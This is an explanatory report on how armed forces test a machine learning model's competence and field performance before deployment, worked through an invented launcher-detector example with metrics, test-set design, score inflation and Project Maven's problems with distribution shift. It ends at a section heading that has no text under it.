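# Assessing a machine learning model's competence and operational performance before military deployment

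## What competence and demonstrated performance mean

Armed forces use machine learning models to search imagery, track targets, plan routes and sift intelligence. A model is a trained component that turns inputs such as images or text into outputs such as labels, scores or paragraphs, using patterns drawn from example data rather than written by a programmer. Before a force relies on a model, someone has to establish what it does well, how it performs in the conditions of use, and whether its users know its limits. Most public rules for this assessment are American.

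In an invented example, a contractor offers a headquarters a model that detects mobile missile launchers in aerial images. The model gave the right answer 94 per cent of the time on the contractor's test images, and the commander has to decide whether to let it guide next month's search. That is a good laboratory score, but most of the decision depends on other information. The commander needs to know what the model can do: which launchers it finds, in what kinds of image, and where it goes wrong. The commander also needs to know how it has performed in conditions like next month's, and whether the staff (the officers and specialists who prepare information and options) understthe model's abilities and past performance well enough to recognise when they should doubt an alert.

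A model's competence is what it does reliably, on which inputs and in which conditions, and where it fails. Its demonstrated operational performance is its measured results when typical users carry out realistic missions in realistic conditions. The contractor's 94 per cent is some evidence of competence on one collection of images, but it is not evidence of operational performance. Evidence of both kinds supports an operating envelope, the stated conditions within which a force has grounds for using the model. A headquarters that has only the 94 per cent figure does not yet have an envelope, because nobody has told it which images the figure covers.

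### Model, system and team

The contractor is selling a model, but the headquarters would use it as part of a system that also includes the aircraft's camera, the software, the data link and the screen that shows alerts. People work with that system, and the mission depends on what this human-machine team gets done.

A model that performs well on its own can still fail as part of a larger system. The launcher detector might find nine in ten launchers on full-resolution images, but the drone's data link may compress those images until a launcher is only a smudge. Engineers may also have to compress the model to fit the onboard computer, which can change its answers. Even when the system works, its users can respond badly to its output. An analyst who has already dismissed forty false alerts that morning may dismiss a correct one that arrives within a minute. Another may forward every alert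 because the screen shows it in red, which is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. The force wants appropriate reliance, meaning that users accept the model's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the US Department of Defense's procedures for operational testing of systems that contain AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI, including the language models that staffs now use.

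Under the manual, testers *may* examine the model as a standalone component, but they *must* examine it together with the rest of the system and the human-machine team. They also have to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions across the operating envelope and beyond it, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Testers therefore have to measure users' understanding, and a training certificate would not be sufficient evidence of it. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general rulebook on operational testing, similarly defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which the "unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, so a model has no operational effectiveness of its own.

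### Reading a score

The 94 per cent came from 1,000 invented test images, 200 of which showed a launcher.

| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a launcher | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Model reports nothing | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The contractor's figure is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, or (180 + 760) / 1,000. Other measures calculated from the same table matter more to the headquarters.

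- **Recall** is the share of real targets that the model finds: 180 / 200, or 90 per cent.
- **Precision** is the share of the model's detections that are correct: 180 / 220, or about 82 per cent.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of target-free cases in which the model reports a target: 40 / 800, or 5 per cent.
- The **base rate** is how common the target is among the cases the model sees: 200 / 1,000, or 20 per cent.

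People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. The same 40 mistakes are 5 per cent of the empty images and 18 per cent of the alerts. An analyst works through alerts, so the analyst's experience of the model follows precision, and precision depends heavily on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

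Testers often put a high proportion of targets in a test set because they need enough of them to measure recall. In the real search area, perhaps one image in 500 shows a launcher, or 20 in 10,000. If the model finds 18 of those 20 and raises 499 false alarms on the other 9,980 images, its precision falls from 82 per cent on the test set to about 3.5 per cent, although its recall and false-alarm rate are unchanged. Its accuracy rises slightly to 95 per cent, but a program that never reported anything would be 99.8 per cent accurate.

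Whether 3.5 per cent is acceptable depends on the job. If analysts would otherwise have looked at all 10,000 images, reviewing only the 517 the model flagged, which include 18 of the 20 launchers, could save them a great deal of work, provided the headquarters can accept missing the other two. If each alert sends an aircraft to look, most of the sorties would find no launcher.

Models of this kind commonly attach a confidence figure to each alert. Calibration is how closely that figure matches how often the model is right. Suppose the detector marked 120 of its 220 test alerts as 95 per cent confident, and 114 were correct. It marked the other 100 as 70 per cent confident, and 66 were correct. The detector would be fairly well calibrated on the test. In the real search area, though, the same arithmetic means that only about 13 per cent of the alerts shown on screen as 95 per cent confident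 would be correct.

Recall and the false-alarm rate may well change outside the laboratory, but all of this assumes that they don't. Different terrain, weather, cameras or camouflage produce distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use.

### Two kinds of test, and who runs them

A developmental test checks whether a system meets its technical specification. For the launcher detector, that might mean 90 per cent recall at a stated image resolution, with an answer within two seconds. An operational test checks whether typical users can accomplish the mission with the system in realistic conditions. In this case, an ordinary imagery cell on a night shift, with the usual data link, would have to find launchers in time for someone to act. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test under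 realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable when used by "typical military users".

In the United States the work divides roughly as follows.

| Who | Job |
|---|---|
| Developer | Builds and trains the model, tests it during development and hands over the data and documents that testers need |
| Programme manager | Answers for cost, schedule and performance; sets up the joint test team; secures testers' access to training data and technical specifications; plans for testing after fielding |
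| Operational test agency | Plans and runs the operational test and evaluates whether a unit can do its mission with the system |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Sets testing policy for the Pentagon; for programmes on an oversight list, approves test plans and reports independently |
| Staff | Works with the system and advises the commander on what its output is worth |
| Commander | Decides whether to rely on the system, for which missions and within what limits |

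Several rules separate the people who judge the system from the people who built it. Each military department has its own operational test agency, which reports directly to the head of the service. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the agency and the Director's office each analyse the test data independently. Contractor employees may take part in an operational test only to the extent that they would operate, maintain or support the system on real missions. Otherwise, in the launcher case, an engineer who knows which alerts to ignore could sit with the analyst and would produce results that the headquarters could never repeat. The test agency also reserves an independent test set that the developer never sees.

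The Director's independence comes from federal law. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, and the Director may give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The U.S. Code also bars the Director from responsibility for developmental testing, except to give advice. The law does not guarantee staffing for the office, which the Pentagon cut sharply starting in May 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

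Developmental testing of AI has a separate guidebook, listed under February 2025 in the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. The manual also gives a role to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who issues guidance and best practice on testing AI. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this officer's organisation is now called the Super Intelligence Office. The new name follows a presidential order on terminology and doesn't mark a technical milestone.

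The manual is department policy, so it has less legal weight than the statute. The Department of War (a name the department has used since a 2025 executive order) still listed the manual as in force in mid-2026, with no recorded change, in its official index, *DoW Manuals & Publications*. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a team with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute, and he named test and evaluation among the barriers to faster AI adoption, according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A headquarters that receives a model therefore cannot assume that anyone applied the manual to it, and has to ask which tests took place and who ran them.

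### Why inherited methods fit poorly

An engineer can read the rules that conventional software follows. If a radar program raises an alert when a return exceeds a certain strength, the code contains that threshold, and a tester can try returns just above and below it. The Department of Defense manual contrasts this with systems that contain AI, whose logic comes from patterns in the training data and whose behaviour often depends on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. Training the same model twice on the same data can produce two different models. If most of the launcher pictures came from desert ranges, where heavy vehicles leave tracks in the sand, the detector may have learned to respond to the tracks. Neither its design documents nor test images from the same ranges would reveal this.

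Testers therefore have to judge a model by its behaviour, and its behaviour on test data is informative only about inputs that resemble the data. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), part of a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, sets out two requirements for a data set, soundness (each example is a legitimate input) and completeness (the examples cover the range of inputs the model could meet). Completeness is much harder to achieve, because rare events yield few examples, events that have not yet happened yield examples only in simulation, and gaps in the data are difficult to find.

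Some of those gaps will appear in use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), in another chapter, treats it as certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data. It also describes the process the Air Force inherited from aircraft testing, in which a system goes through developmental testing, then operational testing, then fielding, and returns to developmental testing if it fails the operational stage. The committee concluded that this process, which had served most Air Force weapons well for about 70 years, fails for AI because engineers have to keep retraining a model as conditions change, and each retraining produces a new version to evaluate. That judgement concerns one service in 2023. The 2024 manual partly addresses the problem, at least on paper, by requiring operational testing to keep pace with the model's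 development and continue after fielding.

Technology readiness levels have a similar weakness. Defence agencies use them to describe how mature a technology is, on a scale from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked successfully in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that a model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a vision model trained mostly on desert may struggle in jungle, and one that excels in clear weather may fail in fog. These are illustrations, and the paper reports no measured failures of a fielded system. The argument holds without them because the scale does not assess the quality of the training data or whether operators know when to distrust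 the output. Browne and Bailey propose assessing both, along with three other criteria, before fielding.

Readiness levels were meant to track maturity, and it is useful to know that a prototype has worked in the field, but a level should not be read as a statement of competence. The launcher detector might earn its level 7 from a single demonstration over desert in clear weather, and a headquarters in the jungle would receive the same rating even though the detector had never been demonstrated over jungle.

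## Defining the task and testing the model in the laboratory

Before anyone runs the launcher detector on a test image, the headquarters and the contractor should write down what performance would be good enough. People who choose a pass mark after seeing the results can usually find one that the model meets. The document must specify which decision the model's output will inform, the operating envelope, the consequences of each kind of error, how well analysts or existing tools do the job today, and the scores the model must reach. For the invented launcher case, it might read as follows.

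| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which images an analyst opens; an alert alone never sends an aircraft |
| Operating envelope | Daylight images from one type of camera, over desert, woodland and snow |
| Cost of a miss | No analyst opens the image, and the launcher may move before the next flight |
| Cost of a false alarm | About a minute of an analyst's time |
| Baseline | Analysts without the model find 80 per cent of the launchers in the images they open, but have time to open only a third of the images |
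| Pass marks | Recall of 90 per cent or more, with the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval (a range that allows for chance in the choice of test images) at 85 per cent or above; recall of 80 per cent or more in every listed condition; a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent or less; an answer within two seconds |

Each pass mark should follow from the other entries. The headquarters expects about 10,000 images a night, nearly all of them empty, so a 6 per cent false-alarm rate means about 600 false alarms. At a minute each, that is ten hours' work, which two analysts can finish in a shift.

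The baseline shows what the headquarters would give up by refusing the model. Analysts who examine a third of the images and find 80 per cent of the launchers in them find only about 27 per cent of all the launchers. A detector with 70 per cent recall might therefore improve on current practice even though it would fail its pass mark, and the commander would have to weigh both facts when deciding whether to use it.

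Under the US Department of Defense manual, the test strategy for a system that contains AI must include the model's metrics, such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how testers will tailor further metrics to the mission.

### Negotiating the requirements

Developers often receive much less information than this. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) describes organisations that separate data scientists from software engineers, or hire an outside firm to build the model, and learn during integration that nobody passed on a requirement. The model might be accurate, for example, but take too long to answer. Maffey and colleagues, three of whom worked at the US Army's AI Integration Center, proposed Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt") as a remedy. It combines a process for negotiating and testing requirements with a free software package.

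The project's documentation, MLTE's *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation*, describes the current process, in which developers meet the people who will own or use the system and fill in a form with them. The form, MLTE's *Negotiation Card*, has fields for the goal, the metric, the baseline, who will use the output and how, and the risks of false positives and false negatives. In its worked example, a model picks out voice recordings of a person of interest, and the goal is accuracy above 90 per cent, against a human baseline of about 60 per cent. A false positive gives an analyst an extra recording to check, while a false negative could leave an investigation without crucial information.

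The developers then train the model and test it against the baseline. If the model falls short, they check whether anything on the card needs to change, retrain the model and test it again. Once it beats the baseline, the two sides negotiate the requirements that come from the rest of the system, such as speed, memory and tolerance of poor images. The developers turn each requirement into a test case with a measurement method and a passing condition, run the tests and write a report. If the users are not satisfied, the two sides negotiate again.

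A vague requirement such as "it should cope with poor images" must be made specific before it can be tested. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) borrows a method from software architecture that breaks a requirement into six parts: a stimulus, its source, the environment, the item under test, the response and a measure of the response. For the launcher detector, the stimulus might be a compressed image, the source the aircraft's data link and the environment normal operations. The item under test is the detector, and the response is its answer. The measure is whether the answer arrives within two seconds and recall is no more than 5 points lower than on uncompressed images.

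Brower-Sinning and colleagues demonstrate the method on a hypothetical app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. One requirement is at least 90 per cent accuracy in each section of the garden. If the requirement applied only to the garden as a whole, good results on roses could hide poor results on succulents. Another requirement is that the app should correctly identify flowers in blurred pictures as often as in sharp ones, and its test case uses a statistical test of whether the two rates differ. With few pictures, such a test often misses a real drop in accuracy on blurred pictures, so a weak model could pass. It would be safer to specify the largest acceptable drop and collect enough pictures to rule out a bigger one.

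There is little evidence that MLTE leads to better models. Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated it in 2023. In 2024, Brower-Sinning and colleagues reported that several teams had adopted it in an organisation where many models had been failing in integration, testing and operation. Developers and product owners said they identified more requirements and caught failures earlier, but the report gives no failure counts from before and after adoption. Carnegie Mellon University's slides, *Establishing the Practice of Integrated T&E for ML Capabilities* (2024), describe very positive feedback from the Army centre that helped build MLTE. All of these accounts come from people involved in developing MLTE.

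There is somewhat better evidence that the problem exists. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, asked 22 practitioners which properties they usually test, or should test. Accuracy made up about 19 per cent of the 128 answers, latency and bias about 6 per cent each, and most other properties came up only once or twice. The sample was small and by invitation, and the question did not separate what practitioners test from what they think they should test. Lewis and colleagues also sorted 80 groups of quality attributes and judged that developers could test 44 of them on the machine learning component alone, leaving the rest for tests of the assembled system.

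### The four data sets

Testers next need data for checking the model against the pass marks. The Department of Defense manual distinguishes four data sets by purpose and by who may see them.

| Data set | Purpose | Does the developer see it? | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Yes | Real or synthetic data; testers may not use it to evaluate operational performance |
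| Validation | Developers check the model's learning and adjust the training settings | Yes | Data from the same population as the training set |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model | Yes | Possibly data from the same population again |
| Independent test | Testers assess the model on data that the developer has never had | No | No item in common with the other sets; realistic scenarios, including unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs |

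Developers need the validation set to choose the best of the many versions of a model they build. The chosen version's validation score tends to overstate its performance, because that version may have won partly by luck. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of the launcher detector, each with a true recall of 90 per cent, and scores them all on 500 launcher images. If their errors were unrelated, the best would score about 92.5 per cent by chance alone. The developer needs to test the chosen version on different images to estimate its true recall.

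The same thing can happen to the test set. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), an early set of recommendations from MIT Lincoln Laboratory to the Pentagon, observed that the defence community often did not follow the machine learning field's practice of keeping test data unseen. It argued that once a developer has received test data, evaluators should no longer treat it as unseen and should bring new data to the next test. It described two ways to limit the exposure. The evaluator can send images without labels and score the answers that the developer returns, or can run the model in-house. Running it in-house is safer, because the developer never gets the images and the evaluator can use them again.

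Brown and colleagues also suggested asking developers to predict their model's score before the evaluator tests it. A large gap between the prediction and the result is a sign of overfitting, meaning the model has learned peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

The manual doesn't specify where the independent test set should come from. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is less demanding on this point. It describes a common practice in which developers set aside 10 to 30 per cent of the original data for testing, which they may divide into a shared test set and independent ones. If they divide it at random, the independent set will have the same cameras, sites and weather as the training set. The test agency therefore needs at least some data from elsewhere to cover the unfamiliar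 conditions that the manual calls for.

The manual gives two examples of how testers might judge whether a test set is adequate. They can measure how much it differs from the training set and check whether it contains the combinations of features found in the operational environment. For the launcher detector, a test set with plenty of snow and plenty of camouflage netting could still have no netted launchers in snow.

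Testers may fill such gaps with synthetic images, but a model can perform well on these by using patterns that real images lack. The guidebook recommends checking that the synthetic and real data are statistically similar and that the model performs similarly on both. A pooled score would hide any difference in performance, so testers should report a separate score for each type of data.

In the launcher case, the test agency assembles an independent set of 1,000 images, half of which show a launcher. The detector finds 450 of the 500 launchers and raises 25 false alarms on the 500 images without one. Its recall is 90 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, the same as in the contractor's own test.

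### How scores become inflated

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the people or software building the model. The manual's rule against shared items prevents the most obvious case, a test image that also appears in the training set, but near-duplicates are harder to exclude. A drone that circles a launcher on a hillside may take hundreds of pictures, no two identical, and a developer who splits them at random will put some in the training set and some in the test set. The model can then do well on the test by recognising that particular launcher and hillside.

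Suppose a rival contractor reports 96 per cent recall on 500 launcher images, of which 400 come from flights that also supplied training images. Its detector found 396 of those 400, but only 84 of the 100 from new flights. The 84 per cent figure is more useful because the headquarters will be sending the detector images from new flights. A developer can avoid this problem by assigning all the images from a flight to a single data set, and doing the same with sites or individual vehicles if the model might recognise those too. Brown and colleagues mention a similar validation technique, in which developers hold out entire categories of data instead of random samples.

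Wrong labels can lower or raise a model's score. If a labeller overlooks a launcher and the model finds it, the tester will count a false alarm. Wrong labels inflate the score when the training and test data contain the same mistake. Suppose one firm labelled both, and 25 of the 500 test "launchers" are really crane trucks. The model has learned to report crane trucks as launchers and flags 24 of the 25, which the tester counts as correct detections. With correct labels, recall would hardly change, at 426 out of 475, or 89.7 per cent. The false-alarm rate would rise from 5 per cent to 49 out of 525, or 9.3 per cent, well above the pass mark.

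The guidebook lists mislabelled data among the problems testers should look for, but gives no figures for how common it is. The MLTE card has a field for the labelling method, and its example entry is a single expert labelling by hand. If that expert made the same mistake consistently, nobody would notice. A second labeller working independently can expose disagreements, and on a test range, records of where each vehicle stood can settle them.

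The guidebook also describes a distortion called "giraffing". If a training set contains too many pictures of giraffes and too few without them, the model starts to detect giraffes that aren't there. A developer who collects many images of launchers but few of empty desert could produce the same fault. A test set with the same imbalance would contain few empty images in which false detections could appear.

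People can also inflate a score by choosing how to calculate it after seeing the results. The launcher detector's independent test gave recall of 90 per cent, accuracy of 92.5 per cent and precision of 94.7 per cent. All three figures are correct, but a seller would choose the precision figure because it is the highest, even though it depends on half the test images showing a launcher. Combined scores allow more room for choice. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, treats the two as equally important. A detector with 95 per cent recall and 70 per cent precision has the same F1 as one with 70 per cent recall and 95 per cent precision, but the second would cause the headquarters to miss six times as many launchers. The guidebook makes testers responsible for checking that the metrics used in training and assessment both reflect what matters to the people who will fight with the system.

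Lowering the alert threshold similarly makes the detector find more launchers but also mistake more empty hillsides for launchers. Developers should set the threshold using the validation data, because a threshold chosen for its results on the test set has been tuned to that set.

Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, call this kind of manipulation p-hacking, after the practice in science of reworking an analysis until it produces the desired result. They illustrate it with hypothetical radars for detecting small drones. In one case, a military buyer sets a threshold of 85 per cent accuracy. The manufacturer trains its model only on data from clear skies and dry ground, and an employee adjusts the data until the model reaches the threshold. The manufacturer then refuses, citing trade secrets, to show how it developed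 the model. In a hailstorm the radar triggers too early, and the base is destroyed. In the other case, a start-up has trained its model only on fixed-wing drones without saying so, and the model misses a rotary-wing one. Calling the second case p-hacking stretches the term, since nobody chose a flattering result, but it misleads the buyer in much the same way.

Janssens and Middeldorp propose pre-registration as a remedy for p-hacking. Before development, the supplier files a description of the data, methods and planned measurements, and then records every later change. They argue that the buyer must demand this at the start, because p-hacking is very difficult or even impossible to detect afterwards. The American manual addresses the same risk through contracts. Test organisations work with the programme manager to obtain the developer's training and validation data, models and training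 methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's own results.

Pre-registration seems to conflict with MLTE, which allows the parties to renegotiate requirements when results disappoint. Renegotiation is sensible early on, when a developer discovers that a requirement was unrealistic or that the requirements omitted a condition such as snow. It becomes dangerous once the independent test has begun, because the easiest way to reach agreement is to lower the pass mark. The parties could keep both practices by dating every change to the card, freezing the card before the independent test and collecting new test data if they change it again.

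### Scores for each condition

A pooled score averages over whatever conditions are in the test set. The invented independent set has 20 launcher images from each of 25 flights.

| Condition | Flights | Launcher images | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, clear | 15 | 300 | 288 | 96% |
| Desert, dust haze | 5 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Woodland | 3 | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Snow | 2 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
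| All | 25 | 500 | 450 | 90% |

The detector reaches 90 per cent overall because most of the images show clear desert. In snow it finds only 60 per cent of launchers, and the headquarters had required 80 per cent. Brown and colleagues recommended measuring performance on subsets such as the snow images, even when nobody knows how often each condition will occur in use. A commander who later learns that snow is forecast can then look up the detector's performance in snow, which can't be worked out from the pooled figure.

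Small subsets, however, produce unreliable figures. Even if the 40 snow images were independent, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either side of 60 per cent. But they came from only two flights, one of which may have had unusually flat light. The result justifies collecting more snow images, but it isn't a precise estimate. Testers should also list the conditions in advance. If they divide the results in 50 different ways, some subset will look bad by chance, and a supplier will be able to find one that looks excellent in the same way.

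Testers also need to check calibration in each condition. Suppose the detector's average confidence across all 475 alerts is 94 per cent, and 450 of them, or about 95 per cent, are correct, so it appears well calibrated. The 32 alerts from snow also had an average confidence of 94 per cent, but only 24 of them, or 75 per cent, were correct. An analyst who had learned to trust the detector's confidence figures in the desert would trust them too much in snow. Calibration matters as much for a detector as for a language model if analysts see its confidence figures, although practitioners in the survey by Lewis and colleagues listed it among the properties that matter more for language models.

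A robustness check measures how quickly performance falls as the inputs get worse. Brown and colleagues recommend plotting the error rate against the size of a disturbance, such as blur, noise or rotation. They prefer a model whose errors increase slowly, even if it scores slightly worse on clean data. Suppose the launcher detector's recall falls from 90 per cent at full resolution to 70 per cent at the compression that the data link applies, while a competitor's falls from 88 per cent to 84. The competitor would suit this headquarters better, although it would rank second in a test on clean images.

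Brown and colleagues also recommend testing the model against both random and worst-case disturbances. To find a worst case, the tester runs an optimisation that searches for the small change most likely to make the model fail on a particular image. Sensor noise is unlikely to produce exactly that change, but they encourage the test even where no adversary is likely to manipulate the inputs, because it can expose weaknesses that do not show in average results.

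Blurring an image with software takes little effort, but the result may not resemble the blur from a vibrating aircraft, so they advise also changing the conditions of the real scene where possible. For the launcher detector, that could mean flying over the same parked vehicle in haze. They extend the method to data from a new sensor or involving a new threat. In these cases, the evaluator might set a more lenient pass mark the further the data is from what the developer expected.

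Some of this requires access that the government may not have. When government testers cannot query a system's model separately, the guidebook recommends testing the whole system for the faults typical of machine learning, including sensitivity to small changes in the input and poor worst-case performance, and using simulation to search for failures.

### How certain the 90 per cent is

Another 500 launcher images would give a slightly different score. If each image were independent evidence, the usual 95 per cent margin for a proportion *p* measured on *n* images would be

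margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 450 launchers detected out of 500, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 2.6 percentage points. The interval runs from 87.4 to 92.6 per cent, so its lower end is above the pass mark of 85 per cent. The same calculation for the false-alarm rate gives 5 per cent, plus or minus 1.9 points.

The images are not independent evidence, because 20 launcher images came from each flight. Images from one flight have the same weather, sun angle and terrain, and often show the same vehicle, so a detector that misses the launcher in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians describe the similarity with a within-cluster correlation, which is 0 if images from the same flight are no more alike in their results than images from different flights, and 1 if the detector always finds all of a flight's launchers or none of them. Testers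 can estimate it from how much recall varies between flights. The design effect then shows how far the clustering reduces the information in the sample:

design effect = 1 + (images per flight − 1) × correlation

With 20 images per flight and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. The 500 images therefore carry about as much information as 104 independent ones (500 / 4.8). Using 104 in the formula increases the margin to about 5.8 points and gives an interval of 84.2 to 95.8 per cent. The lower end is now below 85 per cent, so the detector fails a requirement it appeared to pass. The parties should therefore agree on how to calculate the interval as well as on the pass mark.

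More images from the same flights would hardly reduce the margin. Using 40 launcher images from each of the 25 flights would double the test agency's labelling work but reduce the margin only from 5.8 to 5.5 points. Taking five images from each of 100 flights would keep the total at 500 and reduce the margin to about 3.5 points. Brown and colleagues advise making a test set large enough to keep chance fluctuations small, and for clustered images that mostly means including more flights.

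### What the score supports

The detector has failed two of its pass marks, for snow and for the lower end of the interval. The headquarters could pay for more flights or remove snow from the operating envelope. Without snow, recall rises to 426 out of 460, or about 93 per cent. Removing snow is legitimate if the test report states that the detector failed in snow and the agency confirms the new figure on fresh flights. It would be p-hacking if the contractor simply deleted the snow images and reported the same 93 per cent.

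So far, the test agency can say that this version of the detector probably finds between 84 and 96 of every 100 launchers in daylight, full-resolution images from flights like these 25. Similar flights would have the same camera, the same types of launcher and a similar mix of conditions, with three flights in five over clear desert. The estimate would not apply to a month of snow, even though the headquarters included snow in the envelope it first wrote down. The 1,000 images provide no evidence about night flights, a different camera or a crew that hides its launcher under netting.

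## Why a laboratory score does not carry over to the field

The test agency's 90 per cent recall will hold in next month's search only if launchers and empty ground look much as they did in the test images, the aircraft carries the same model the agency tested, and the images reach that model in the same condition as in the test. Precision also depends on how many launchers are in the search area. The agency's confidence interval allows for sampling error, but it applies to next month's flights only if they come from the same population as the test data.

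### New terrain, seasons and sensors

A launcher detector trained on desert images may have learned to look for tracks in the sand, or for little more than a dark rectangle on pale ground. Over forest, it misses launchers because the ground is no longer pale, and it raises more false alarms because the gaps between trees also look like dark rectangles.

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone video, has run into this problem repeatedly. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the programme, told The Wire China that models which had become good enough over desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models couldn't recognise tanks, or objects in snow.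 They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing strike damage.

The Maven team responded by collecting satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and having the vendors retrain the models. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), describes calls to Microsoft and Amazon for better models overnight. Scores began to recover, which suggests that the models could do the task but had lacked local data. But the recovery took time, which a force may not have much of at the start of a war.

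A review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that the models succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan, before their performance fell in the Philippines. It also reports that unfamiliar backgrounds caused false alarms, with early models labelling clouds as flying school buses, trees as people and rocks as buildings. All these accounts rely on one reporter's work and give percentages without a sample size or a definition of accuracy. The drop in performance is credible, but the figures are not a sound basis for predicting how far another model's performance would fall.

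The problem predates Maven. According to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report by the US policy group SCSP, earlier automation was so sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain that it reinforced a belief that only human analysts could interpret complex scenes.

A new sensor can cause the same problem even when the terrain does not change. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, relayed by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), reported a US Air Force experiment described by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer. An experimental target-recognition model first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its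 confidence was 90 per cent.

The model was right 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence in those answers was 90 per cent. This is evidence that calibration can fail under distribution shift. The 90 per cent was not a laboratory test score, so the size of the fall in accuracy is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the failure. Simpson was speaking from memory or notes at a public event, and the report doesn't give the number of images. The result should still worry a headquarters, because an analyst watching the confidence figure would have had no warning of the errors.

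Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that a model becomes brittle when its data contain too much from one vantage point and too little from others. While developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, armed forces have plenty of overhead imagery but few pictures of an adversary's missiles from other angles.

Conditions such as haze and a low sun can also be harmless separately but harmful together. If the headquarters listed four kinds of weather, three terrains, three camera angles and three seasons, there would be 108 combinations, too many to fly. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes combinatorial testing, which chooses a small set of cases that includes every pair, or every triple, of conditions. Twelve well-chosen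 flights would cover every pair in this example. The method rests on evidence from ordinary software, where interactions among a few inputs trigger most failures, and it can't cover a condition that nobody listed.

### A different base rate

Precision depends on the base rate, so it can fall sharply when launchers are rarer, even over the same desert with the same camera. In the agency's independent test, where half the images showed a launcher, precision was 95 per cent (450 of 475 alerts). The table shows results for the same invented detector, with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, on sets of 10,000 images with fewer and fewer launchers.

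| Launchers appear in | True detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 image in 2 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 image in 10 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1 image in 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 image in 1,000 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

When one image in 100 contains a launcher, five out of six alerts are false, even though the model has not changed. To restore 95 per cent precision without losing recall, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

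Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections. If the area held 20 targets and the model found all of them, about one detection in 500 would be correct. The published figure doesn't show how many of the incorrect detections reached an analyst, since software can filter out the lowest-confidence ones first.

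A change in the base rate is easier to deal with than a change of terrain, because the staff can calculate its effect in advance. If launchers and empty ground look the same as before and only their proportions differ, the odds that an alert is correct change as follows:

field odds = test odds × (field base-rate odds / test base-rate odds)

Suppose half the images in a test contain launchers and 95 per cent of the model's alerts are correct, which is odds of 19 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 in the test but 1 to 99 in the field, where only one image in 100 contains a launcher. This lowers the odds that an alert is correct to 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16 per cent. The display could show 16 per cent instead of 95 per cent if someone can estimate the base rate in the search area.

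### An enemy who adapts

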